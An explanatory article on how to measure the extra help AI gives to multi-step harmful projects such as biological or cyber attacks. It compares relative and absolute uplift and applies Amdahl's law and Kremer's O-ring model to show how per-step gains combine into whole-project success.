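# When partial AI help with a multi-step harmful project greatly raises its chance of success

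## What uplift means for a project with many steps

In AI safety, uplift is how much more a person or group can achieve with an AI system than with other available resources such as the internet. Researchers mostly use the word when they discuss misuse, for example how much an AI system would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. A project that could do catastrophic harm usually has many steps, and an AI system may help a great deal with some of them and hardly at all with the rest. Two people can agree on how much AI helps with each step and still disagree, by a large factor, about how much it helps with the project as a whole.

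Researchers who study human performance also use "uplift" for any measurable gain from AI access, whether or not harm is involved. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends replacing the phrase "human uplift study" with a plainer description that names the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison. For a project with many steps, the outcome causes the most confusion of the four, because success on one step is different from success on the whole project.

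AI companies measure uplift because their own safety rules depend on it. The large developers publish frameworks listing capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards, and describe several of those capabilities by how much a model helps people. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes AI systems that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the middle of three risk tiers for the same field begins where a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help they could not have had otherwise. OpenAI's wording may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its companion document,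 the Preparedness Framework, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

The words "significantly" and "meaningful" don't specify an amount of uplift. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for basing two of its thresholds on "material uplift", which the company says trials can measure, without stating how much uplift would count as material.

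Governments now care for similar reasons. OpenAI wrote its framework partly to comply with a California law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The severe harms the framework covers include a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out such help is a weaker result than finding it, so it matters a good deal what the tests measure.

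### Why the comparison is with existing tools

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful capability uplift as the marginal gain beyond what conventional tools already make possible. A model that correctly answers a dangerous question gives no uplift if the person would have found the same answer in a textbook or in search results. They object that red-teamers, who try to draw harmful output from a model, usually stop when the harmful text appears and don't check whether a motivated person with a search engine would have got just as far.

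Trials deal with this by including a control arm: participants who work without the AI system, usually with internet access only. Vaccaro and colleagues want this group to keep its search engine and its documentation, because taking them away would depress unassisted performance and make the AI look more useful than it is. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study from Amazon, followed the same principle and gave their control participants a traditional search engine. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

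The companies use different baselines, however. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) specifies a baseline "without generative AI". For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. It makes sense to fix the baseline at a past date, because a company that compared each new model only with the previous one could record a small gain every time while the total gain grew very large.

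But a trial cannot easily recreate the conditions of 2021. Its control participants search today's internet, where search engines often put AI-written answers at the top of the page. The gap between the two groups may therefore be smaller than the uplift described in the frameworks, even if the researchers run the trial perfectly.

### Time, chance of success and scale

AI can change at least three things about a project: how long it takes, how likely it is to succeed, and how large or how good the result is. With AI help, someone who would have finished in a year may finish in six months, someone who would have failed may succeed, and someone who would have succeeded anyway may produce a more damaging result. OpenAI lists the last two, "lowering the barriers to entry" and increasing the potential impact, as distinct ways in which a model could add to risk.

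Scale has several parts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "volume uplift" as the number of attempts multiplied by the number of actors when AI is available, divided by the same product at baseline. It treats "target uplift", an attacker's ability to move from small victims to larger and possibly better-defended ones, separately and gives no simple equation for it. These quantities need not rise together. In one modelled espionage scenario, AI reduced the estimated number of attacks.

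Saving time on a step can raise a project's chance of success, because a person who works faster may have time to try again after a failure. This depends on whether the person notices the failure and has the resources for another attempt. Evidence that AI halves the time a step takes is therefore not enough to show that the project succeeds more often.

The choice among these outcomes should depend on how the harm is expected to happen. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson and colleagues likewise argue that the meaning of uplift should follow from an explicit, if abstract, model of the risk. The chance of success matters most if the danger is that many more people could finish a project at all, but time may matter more if the danger is that a capable group could finish before anyone intervened.

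### Relative and absolute uplift

When the outcome is the chance of success, p₀ is the chance without AI and p₁ is the chance with it. Relative uplift is the ratio p₁ / p₀. Absolute uplift is the difference p₁ − p₀, in percentage points.

Relative and absolute uplift can rank the same two projects in opposite orders. If AI help raises one project's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, the relative uplift is 10 and the absolute uplift is 0.9 percentage points. If it raises another's from 50% to 59%, the relative uplift is only 1.18, but the absolute uplift is 9 percentage points. Over a thousand attempts at each, AI would add about 9 successes to the first project and about 90 to the second.

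The link between the measures is simple:

absolute uplift = p₀ × (relative uplift − 1)

A ratio is therefore little help in estimating added harm unless the baseline is also given. Predicting how many more attacks to expect requires the absolute increase in the chance of success and the number of attempts. Estimating the harm also requires the damage each success would do. Google's phrase "additional expected harm" comes closest to this measure.

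The ratio is still useful because people often have a rough idea of how frequently some kind of disaster has happened, but almost no idea of the chance that any given attempt would succeed. If a country has suffered one such disaster in a century, and AI makes every attempt ten times more likely to succeed while the number of attempts stays the same, the country should expect about one a decade. Anthropic writes that developers should be able to argue that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. It is unclear whether that phrase covers a user whose chance of success rises from 0.1% to 1%, which is a tenfold increase but still means failing 99 times in 100.

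Ratios are also unstable when the baseline is small. If the first project's true baseline were 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the relative uplift would double to 20, while the absolute uplift would rise only from 0.9 to 0.95 percentage points. At a baseline of zero, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues, who propose the ratio as the main measure of uplift, accept this and treat an infinite value as a warning that the model has made someone capable of a task they could not do before. That is reasonable if the baseline really is zero, but a trial can record no successes even when the true chance is well above zero. If each person in a control arm of ten had a 26% chance of success, all ten would still fail about one time in twenty.

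They also apply the ratio to any measure of performance, including speed and graders' scores, and see it as an advantage that this makes results comparable across tasks. The results are less comparable than they seem. By their tally, participants in an Anthropic trial who used its model Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high on a planning task as those who didn't. It does not follow that their plans were 2.5 times as likely to work, since a plan can earn most of the marks and still contain an error that would make it fail.

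### A project with ten steps

A step is a part of a project that someone must complete for the project to succeed. Whole-project success means that the same person or group completes every step. Gupta and colleagues had expert reviewers rate each part of a written plan for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, and separately estimate the chance that the entire chain would work. Assessing the risk of catastrophe requires the second kind of judgement, but the first is much easier to make, and most evidence about AI assistance concerns single tasks. Estimating whole-project success from single-step results requires a rule for combining steps.

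An artificial example shows how much the rule matters. Imagine a project with these features:

- It has ten steps, which one person carries out in order, and each step takes one week.
- Without AI, every step succeeds with probability 0.6.
- An AI system raises that probability to 0.9 on five of the steps and does nothing for the other five.

Suppose also that success on one step does not affect the chance of success on the next, and that there are no second attempts. Neither assumption holds in real projects, where people constantly make second attempts. The AI may also shorten the five steps it helps with, but the example does not specify by how much.

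On each assisted step, the relative uplift is 1.5 and the absolute uplift is 30 percentage points. The chance of failing the step drops from 0.4 to 0.1. These gains are sizeable but not spectacular, and AI helps with only half the steps. Must the total gain therefore be modest?

One answer is yes, based on Amdahl's law. Under this rule from computing, the share of time spent on work that does not get faster limits the total speed-up. The other five steps take as long as before, however quickly the person gets through the five assisted ones.

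In the O-ring model, an economic model of production, one bad step can ruin the whole, so the success probabilities of all the steps multiply. If a harmful project works this way and AI help improves several of its steps, each improvement multiplies the chance of finishing the project, and several moderate gains can compound into a large one.

People who stress the practical barriers to attacks often reason in one of these two ways without saying which. Olvera, who interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, writes that AI researchers start by looking for places where AI could help, whereas practitioners start with the most critical limiting factors. Olvera grants that AI already makes some steps easier and cheaper, but doubts that near-term progress will change the overall difficulty as much as many people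 think.

A bottleneck is the step that most limits a project's speed or chance of success. If the bottleneck is slow work that AI cannot speed up, then by Amdahl's law there is a ceiling on how much faster AI can make the whole project. If it is a step that most people fail, the project's chance of success is found by multiplying the chances of passing each step. That chance may stay low even with AI's help, but this alone does not settle how many times higher AI has made it.

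OpenAI's framework briefly makes a similar argument. Its reasons for treating nuclear threats differently from biological and chemical ones include "significant physical barriers to success", but it does not specify whether those barriers mainly delay a project or mainly defeat it. OpenAI may well not need that distinction for its purpose, since a barrier that stops nearly everyone keeps the absolute risk small either way, but estimating relative uplift requires it.

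Olvera also argues that AI makes other kinds of attack easier, so it may not yet give an attacker much reason to switch to a biological one. This argument is about how many people would start a biological project, so it doesn't depend on the project having many steps. It could be right even if AI greatly raised the chance of success for those who did start.

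## The time argument: Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law began as an argument about how to build fast computers. In the 1960s many engineers expected large gains to come only from linking processors to work on one problem. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, replied that some of the work could not be divided among processors. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs managed data, which Amdahl called housekeeping, and these instructions seemed to be sequential. A special-purpose machine might halve that overhead, but Amdahl thought it highly improbable that anyone could cut it to a third. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit a computer to between five and seven times the sequential rate, however many processors handled the rest.

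Simple arithmetic gives roughly these figures. If housekeeping takes 40% of the running time and a better design halves it, 20% of the original time remains even if everything else takes no time, so the program runs at most five times as fast. Cutting the housekeeping to a third leaves about 13%, for a limit of 7.5 times. The editors who reprinted the paper in 2007 remark that it has no equations, so the formula that now bears Amdahl's name came later.

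### The formula

Suppose a job takes time T. A new tool speeds up one part of the job, which used to take a share f of the time, and makes that part s times as fast. The rest still takes (1 − f)T. The assisted part used to take fT and now takes fT/s. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the overall speed-up, S:

S = T / ((1 − f)T + fT/s) = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows, f/s approaches zero and S approaches its upper limit, 1/(1 − f). This limit depends only on 1 − f, the share of the original time spent on work that the tool doesn't speed up.

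| Share of time sped up (f) | Part is 2 times as fast | 10 times | 100 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |

Increasing the tool's speedup from tenfold to a hundredfold hardly changes the project's overall speed if the tool helps with work that takes half the time, but nearly doubles it if that work takes 90% of the time.

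In the ten-step project described earlier, each step takes a week and AI helps with five of them. If AI made those five steps instantaneous, the project would take five weeks instead of ten. Here f is 0.5, so AI could at most double the project's speed by accelerating those five steps.

The share f is a share of time, which can differ a lot from the share of steps. Suppose the five assisted steps had taken only two days each, while the others still took a week. AI would still help with half the steps, but those steps would take up only 10 of the 45 days, so the ceiling would fall to about 1.29.

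Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, uses the formula to caution against hasty conclusions about AI in chip design, where one vendor has reported a speed-up of up to 50 times in a selected workflow. If engineers spend 20% of their time producing a candidate design, and AI makes that part 20 times as fast, they reach an accepted design only 1.235 times as fast. Wang offers the 20% as an illustration, not a measurement.

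The ceiling rises when AI starts to help with another part of the work. In another of Wang's invented examples, a design change takes 100 units of time: 20 for producing the candidate, 10 for coordination and 70 for checking. Producing the candidate 20 times as fast cuts the total to 81. If the engineers could also safely reuse three-quarters of their earlier checks, with 4 units of time spent on record-keeping, the total would fall to 32.5, about a third of the original. The value of f in a field can therefore change. Amdahl also acknowledged that engineers had overcome one bottleneck after another, although it was always hard to foresee how they would overcome the next.

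### What the law takes for granted

The formula is exact only if the work is fixed, the steps happen one after another, every step eventually succeeds, and speeding up one part changes nothing else.

In real projects, steps often don't all run in sequence. When some can run in parallel, the finishing time depends on the longest chain of steps that have to wait for each other. Speeding up a step outside that chain saves no time. In Wang's example, a design is ready before a mandatory review, so producing it sooner doesn't bring the review forward. Overlapping steps can save time, since people who start checking while the AI is still producing may finish sooner even if the total amount of work stays the same.

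The argument also assumes that speeding up one step doesn't change how long the others take, but it can. Faster drafting may lengthen checking by producing more material to check, while better drafts may shorten it.

In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) disputed the assumption that the amount of work is fixed. His group at Sandia National Laboratories had run three engineering simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. The serial share was between 0.4% and 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200, but the group reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021.

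The difference arose because the group had made the problems larger. People with a more powerful computer usually run a more detailed simulation instead of finishing the old one sooner, and serial tasks such as loading the program don't grow with the amount of detail. Gustafson therefore held the running time constant and asked how long a single processor would have needed for the larger problem. If s′ is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine and N is the number of processors, the answer is:

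scaled speed-up = s′ + (1 − s′)N

The same reasoning applies to a person with an AI system. Someone who still spends half of each week on assisted work, and does that work ten times as fast, gets through in one week what used to take 5.5. On a fixed job where the assisted work originally took half the time, the same tool gives a speed-up of only 1.82. The figures differ because Gustafson's formula measures how much more people get done in a given time, while Amdahl's measures how much sooner they finish a given job.

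A harmful project with a fixed list of required steps looks more like Amdahl's case, since ten times as much planning does not complete a physical step. Gustafson's reply is more relevant to the project's scale, because a group that plans faster may use the time it saves to attempt something more ambitious.

### Human judgement as the slow part

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) also applies the law to intellectual work. It models a task as a long sequence of decisions. An AI system can make the routine ones from what it has already learned, but the novel ones need a human to specify what is wanted. The novel share replaces 1 − f in Amdahl's formula, so if 90% of scientific labour is routine, AI can speed up science by at most about ten times.

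Liang points out that this fits a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. The agreement only weakly supports the model, because the 90% is a round number that Liang assumes. That figure also gives ten years, the slow end of Amodei's range.

The novel share also seems to be shrinking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's success rate on the company's most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the results, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but such a large rise suggests that a ceiling calculated from last year's tools may already be too low.

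Liang also concludes that the bottleneck restricts research at the frontier but hardly restricts the use of existing knowledge, such as weaponising known biology or carrying out known cyberattacks. If this is right, a shortage of human insight won't do much to slow down someone who copies what others have done. However, Liang's model leaves out physical work and waiting, which Liang says come on top of the time spent thinking. The time argument about misuse therefore has to rest mainly on physical work and waiting.

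### Evidence from software and AI research

Anthropic's engineering shows that a gain on one activity can be much larger than the gain overall. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported, from the company's stock-market filing, that daily code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Yet Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a report on the models' capabilities and risks published in September, reported no sustained doubling of the pace of the company's AI progress.

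One of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy is a doubling. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) explains that this means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole improve, not doubling each developer's productivity.

Both findings are consistent with Amdahl's law. If 45 times the code meant that engineers wrote code 45 times as fast, the overall speed-up would still be less than twofold if writing code originally took less than about 51% of the time needed for progress. A share that small is believable for a company that also has to choose experiments, run them and interpret the results.

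But the calculation relies on too literal a reading of the 45. Code volume doesn't measure quality, and an AI system may write a long solution where an engineer would have written a short one. TecStudio notes that Anthropic does not treat the increase in code volume as an equal gain in productivity. In the second quarter, when the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2024, Anthropic called the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Even if the company calculated the two figures somewhat differently, it is hard to believe that its engineers became more than five times as productive from one quarter to the next.

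In March, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff to compare their output using its Mythos Preview model with what they would have produced without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median estimate was about four times as much output with the model, though the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

The restriction to projects they would have worked on anyway matters. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic cites this as an example of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. The fixes were useful, but nothing the company had been waiting for arrived four years sooner because of them. Gustafson's point applies here too, since people find more things to do with code when it becomes easier to produce.

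Anthropic names Amdahl's law in describing how human review became a new bottleneck as its staff produced more code. Liang cites a similar finding by the software analytics company Faros AI. Its 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers showed that they wrote more code, but their companies delivered software no faster.

Liang also discusses a 2025 trial by the evaluation organisation METR, in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them but believed they had been 20% faster. According to Liang, specifying the work and checking the results took more time than the AI saved. The trial used early-2025 tools, so it is weak evidence about how current ones perform. METR's follow-up experiment became unreliable because developers refused to work without AI.

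None of this proves that Amdahl's law explains why Anthropic's overall progress had not doubled. AI progress also depends on computing power, and later improvements may be harder to find than earlier ones.

The finding may not last long either. By September AI was doing much more than writing code. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the company's estimate that Claude was leading about a quarter of its research and development. According to Europa Press, Anthropic wrote in the November filing that it could imminently meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress, judging by the models it expects to have rather than current ones. It added that its data on the pace of progress arrive late, so it may recognise an acceleration only after it has happened. As AI takes over more of the research and reviewing, f rises, which raises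 the ceiling.

### The argument applied to misuse

Someone who doubts that AI makes catastrophic attacks much easier can make a good case from Amdahl's law. An AI system can answer questions and draft plans almost instantly, but it cannot do a person's physical work through a chat window, make suppliers deliver sooner or speed up a process that takes a fixed amount of time. If reading and planning take 30% of a year-long project, even a perfect adviser that eliminated both would leave more than eight months of work, so the project would go at most 1.43 times as fast.

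This argument holds however large s becomes, whereas most reassurances about AI risk stop holding when a better model comes out. It fails only if AI takes over some of the work that is now outside f, for example by operating laboratory equipment. Anthropic makes a similar point about beneficial research when it writes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. A long project also gives the people involved more time to give up, and gives others more time to stop them.

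This is correct as a claim about time if the estimate of f is correct. But S is a ratio of two finishing times, and the formula does not include the chance of success.

Suppose that AI raises the chance of success on five steps of the ten-step project from 0.6 to 0.9 but saves no time on any of them. Then s and S are both 1, so AI provides no benefit as measured by Amdahl's law, even though the person is now more likely to finish the project. If AI instead makes the five steps instantaneous but leaves the chance of success on each at 0.6, the project runs twice as fast, but a person with one attempt at each step is as likely to fail as before. The ceiling of 2 therefore limits the speedup but not the relative uplift.

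Amdahl had no reason to include failure, because a working computer eventually completes all its instructions. For a harmful project, assuming that every step eventually succeeds leaves out much of what we want to know. If a person would never have finished without AI, there is no unassisted finishing time to compare with. The formula also leaves out second attempts and deadlines.

The time argument is therefore most informative about capable groups that would have succeeded without AI, and least about novices who would have failed.

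## The failure argument: success probabilities that multiply

A project that needs every step to succeed can fail at any one of them. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a single joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where two rubber O-rings should have kept hot gas from escaping. The temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C), 15°F colder than at any earlier launch. Cold rubber springs back slowly after compression, so the rings probably failed to close the gap in time. The commission found that the engines, fuel tank, orbiter and payload had not contributed.

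### Kremer's O-ring theory

In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), the economist Kremer named a model of production after the accident. He wanted to explain why income per person, adjusted for prices, was twenty times as high in the United States as in Bangladesh. Differences in machinery and other capital seemed too small to account for such gaps.

In the model, a product requires n tasks, with one worker on each. A worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's full value that one can expect to remain after that worker has done the task. A worker with a q of 0.95 might do the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruin the product the other 5%, or might always take 5% off its value. The model combines the skills like this:

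expected output = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × ... × qₙ) × n × B

Here k is the amount of capital, α sets how much extra capital raises output, and B is output per worker when everyone performs perfectly with one unit of capital.

Because the skills multiply, halving q in two of the tasks cuts output by 75%, however good the other workers are. Small differences in skill also produce large differences in output. Ten workers with a q of 0.95 preserve about 60% of the product's value, while ten with a q of 0.90 preserve about 35%.

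Kremer assumes that workers make mistakes independently of each other and that firms can't replace quality with quantity, since two mediocre chefs can't do the work of one good one. He notes an exception for critical tasks with a backup worker, such as flying an aeroplane.

The paper's evidence is indirect. Kremer lists ten patterns that fit the model, such as rich countries specialising in complicated products and firms tending to pay well in all their occupations or in none, but concedes that each may have other causes. The case for thinking that a harmful project works this way should therefore rest on the definition of a required step, not on the model being well known in economics. If the project fails whenever one step fails, the person has to complete every step.

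### The ten-step project

For a harmful project, the useful part of Kremer's formula is the product in the brackets. If p₁ is the chance of completing step 1, p₂ the chance of completing step 2 and so on, and success on one step doesn't affect the others, the chance of whole-project success is:

P = p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ

In the ten-step project, every step succeeds with probability 0.6 without AI, and AI raises that to 0.9 on five steps.

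- Without AI, P = 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.
- With AI, P = 0.9⁵ × 0.6⁵, or about 4.6%.

The relative uplift is 7.6, well above the twofold limit that Amdahl's law put on the speed-up. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calls this ratio of overall success probabilities "efficacy uplift".

Dividing the second line by the first cancels the five unassisted steps, which appear in both, and leaves 1.5⁵, the product of the gains on the assisted steps. The absolute uplift is only 4 percentage points, and the person still fails about 95 times in 100.

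Gains that look negligible on a single step can compound in the same way if there are enough steps. Someone who has a 97% chance of completing each of 100 steps has a 4.8% chance of finishing the project. If AI raises the chance on every step to 99%, the chance of finishing rises to 36.6%. The relative uplift is about 1.02 on each step and 7.7 on the project. A researcher who tested one of those steps on a few dozen people would almost certainly miss the difference.

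In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas makes the same point about ordinary work. A cook who follows most of the steps in a recipe hasn't made the dish. The usual measures of how much AI affects a job add up its effects on the tasks as though each task stood alone. Averaging gains across steps is the same mistake. In the ten-step project, the average relative uplift per step is 1.25, but the uplift for the whole project is 7.6.

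### A ceiling on relative uplift

Like the time argument, the failure argument has a ceiling. Kremer doesn't give a formula for it, but the one here takes a few lines to derive from the product of the success probabilities.

Let P₀ be the chance of whole-project success without AI. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(1/P₀) = ln(1/p₁) + ln(1/p₂) + ... + ln(1/pₙ)

The quantity ln(1/p) is zero for a step that never fails and grows as the step gets harder, so it works as a measure of difficulty that one can add up. Let g be the share of the total difficulty that comes from the steps AI helps with. Perfect help would raise the success probability of each of those steps to 1, which removes their share and leaves the rest. If P₁ is the chance of success with perfect help:

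ln(1/P₁) = (1 − g) × ln(1/P₀)

P₁ = P₀^(1−g)

maximum relative uplift = P₁ / P₀ = P₀^(−g)

In the ten-step project, g is 0.5 because all the steps are equally hard and AI helps with half of them. The ceiling on relative uplift is therefore about 12.9. The actual relative uplift is 7.6, because AI raises the success probability of each of those five steps to 0.9 rather than 1.

If a project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and the assisted steps make up a quarter of the difficulty, perfect help with those steps could make success 10 times as likely. If the assisted steps made up a quarter of the time, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to a factor of 1.33.

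| Chance of success without AI (P₀) | Share 0.1 | Share 0.25 | Share 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.26 | 1.78 | 3.16 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.58 | 3.16 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.51 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.98 | 31.6 | 1,000 |
| Amdahl's ceiling on speed | 1.11 | 1.33 | 2 |

The share is g, the share of difficulty, in the first four rows and f, the share of time, in the last row. The ceiling on relative uplift depends heavily on how unlikely success was to begin with, whereas Amdahl's ceiling is the same however long the project takes.

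There is no reason to expect f and g to be similar. Nearly everyone who tries a step may fail at it, even if it takes only an afternoon. Another step may be six months of waiting that never fails, which adds a lot to the project's time but nothing to its difficulty. The time argument relies on both physical work and waiting, but only the physical work is likely to matter much here, and how much depends on how often people fail at it.

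g depends mostly on the hard steps. By this measure, a step with a 1% chance of success is as difficult as about 44 steps with a 90% chance. AI can make success at most 1.11 times as likely on a 90% step, but up to 100 times as likely on a 1% step. The number of steps AI helps with is therefore a poor guide to g. An AI system that helps with nine steps out of ten may have little room to raise the project's chance of success if the tenth is where people usually fail.

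### What the unassisted steps still limit

However good the AI becomes at its five steps, the person in the ten-step project still has to complete the other five alone. The chance of doing that is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, so the whole project's chance of success can't exceed 7.8% unless AI helps with those steps too. The practitioners Olvera interviewed, who start from the most critical limiting factors, are right that unassisted steps cap the absolute chance of success, just as unassisted work caps the speed in Amdahl's law.

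But hard steps without AI help don't reduce the ratio. Suppose one of these steps has a 1% chance of success instead of 60%. The overall chance falls to about 1 in 10,000 without AI and about 1 in 1,300 with it, which is still a 7.6-fold increase. The 1% step is a good reason to think that the danger from one person is small, but not that AI leaves it unchanged.

If one step has no chance of success, the product is zero with or without AI help on the other steps, and the ratio is undefined. It therefore matters a great deal whether "a novice can't do this" means never or one time in a hundred, and people rarely specify which. Some steps may well be impossible for a small or inexperienced group, and help with the others then makes no difference until that changes.

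AI help also makes it more worthwhile to improve the steps AI can't help with. In Kremer's model, a firm gains most from a skilled worker when its other workers are skilled too, since good work on one task is worth little if someone else ruins the product. Similarly, in the ten-step harmful project without AI, raising one step from 0.6 to 0.9, perhaps by recruiting a specialist, would add 0.3 percentage points to the chance of success. Once AI has improved five other steps, the same recruit would add 2.3 points.

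### Long odds as reassurance

Compounding failures are more often cited as a reason not to worry. Mueller (2008), in *The Atomic Terrorist*, argued that terrorists trying to set off a nuclear weapon would have to overcome a series of independent barriers, which made the likelihood of success "vanishingly small". More recently, eurydicelives made a similar case about AI and biology in *Omniscience is Not Omnipotence*, under the heading "A Large Product of Numbers Less Than One". According to the essay, several of the steps have failure rates above 10%, and each step adds a risk that somebody will notice. Multiplying the probabilities of success at every step gives a very low number.

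If the probabilities are right, so is the conclusion about P₀, but it doesn't follow that AI makes little difference. The ceiling on relative uplift, P₀^(−g), rises as P₀ falls, so the compounding that makes success unlikely also makes a large relative uplift possible. If a project has one chance in a million and AI could remove a quarter of the difficulty, success could become up to 32 times as likely. The chance would still be only about 1 in 32,000, which is reassuring for a single attempt but less so for many.

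The essay also makes a better argument, that "thinking is really not the hard part". If resources, equipment and time cause nearly all the failures, then g is small, which limits the relative uplift. With a baseline of 1 in 10,000 and a g of 0.05, perfect help could make success at most 1.6 times as likely. But eurydicelives grants that AI can help people troubleshoot experiments. Good advice on why a physical step went wrong may help someone do better at it next time, even though the AI did none of the physical work. So g can include steps that AI can't perform itself, and we can't estimate g by sorting steps into thinking and doing.

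Multiplying many probabilities is also easy to misuse, because the result depends on how finely an analyst divides the work. Kremer gives the example of a waiter, whose job can be treated as one task with a q of 0.97 or as three (orders, serving and payment), each with a q of about 0.99. When a step is divided, each part needs a higher probability to give the same product. An analyst who splits a 90% step into three and cautiously gives each part 90% cuts the estimate for that step to 73% without having learned anything about the project.

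This may be one reason such estimates disagree so much. In *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, Downes and Hobbs (2017) found that expert estimates of the annual chance of a nuclear terrorist attack ranged from one in three billion (Mueller's figure) to more than one in two. They conclude that there is too little relevant experience for such numbers to be meaningful, and that the models are more useful for showing where people disagree.

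Uncertainty that large about P₀ would make the ceiling nearly useless. Annual figures for the whole world are not chances per attempt, but if the chance per attempt were equally uncertain, the ceiling for a g of 0.25 could be anywhere between 1.2 and 234. The relative uplift is easier to estimate because the unassisted steps cancel out, so an analyst needs only the gain on each assisted step. This advantage of the failure argument depends on the assumption that success on one step is independent of success on another.

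### When success on one step goes with success on another

Kremer's own example shows how independence can fail. The Challenger joint had two O-rings, a primary and a secondary. If each failed one time in a hundred for unrelated reasons, both would fail together one time in ten thousand. But both rings were cold on the morning of the launch, and the second ring helped much less when one cause could disable both. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, only four of 21 launches at 61°F or above had left signs of heat damage on the O-rings, while every launch below that temperature had.

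For given success rates on each required step, the chance of completing the whole chain is higher than the product of those rates if a shared cause makes failures tend to occur together. The failures then spoil fewer attempts, so more attempts have no failures at all. When one step is instead a backup for another, a shared cause of failure makes disaster more likely, because both tend to fail at once.

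When people differ in skill, multiplying the average success rates for each step can understate the chance of completing a project. Suppose a three-step project is attempted by equal numbers of strong and weak people, who succeed at each step with probability 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. Within each group, the steps are independent. The average success rate on every step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 12.5% for the whole project. The correct figure is 36.5%, because the strong group finishes 72.9% of the time and the weak group 0.1%.

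The product formula still works if each probability refers only to people who have completed the earlier steps. Half of the participants pass step 1, and nine out of ten of those who pass are strong. As a result, 82% of the people who pass step 1 also pass step 2, and 89% of the people who pass step 2 also pass step 3. Multiplying 0.5, 0.82 and 0.89 gives 36.5%. A researcher who tests each step on a fresh sample of people will measure 50% every time.

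Now suppose that AI helps only one of the groups:

| | Average step success | Whole-project success | Step uplift | Step uplift cubed | Whole-project uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 36.5% | – | – | – |
| Weak group rises from 0.1 to 0.3 | 60% | 37.8% | 1.2 | 1.73 | 1.04 |
| Strong group rises from 0.9 to 1.0 | 55% | 50.1% | 1.1 | 1.33 | 1.37 |

When AI helps the weak group, the average gain on each step is a factor of 1.2, but the gain on the whole project is 1.04, far below the 1.73 obtained by multiplying three such step gains. When AI helps the strong group, the gain is smaller on each step but much larger on the whole project. Multiplying average step gains can therefore badly overstate the relative uplift and can rank two AI systems in the wrong order.

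The 1.04 hides a dramatic change within the weak group, whose chance of finishing rises from 0.1% to 2.7%, a relative uplift of 27. It hardly affects the total because almost all the successes came from the strong group anyway. To get the relative uplift for everyone together, one should weight each group's relative uplift by its share of the successes without AI:

overall relative uplift = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + ...

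Here R₁ is the relative uplift in group 1, and w₁ is group 1's share of all unassisted successes. In the example, the weak group's share is only 0.14%.

Novices surely far outnumber experts in any field where expertise takes years, so the two groups are unlikely to be equal in size. If 99% of the people were weak, they would account for 12% of the unassisted successes, and the same AI help would give an overall relative uplift of 4.1. That is far more than the 1.04 for equal groups, but still much less than the 23 one would get by multiplying the average gains on the three steps.

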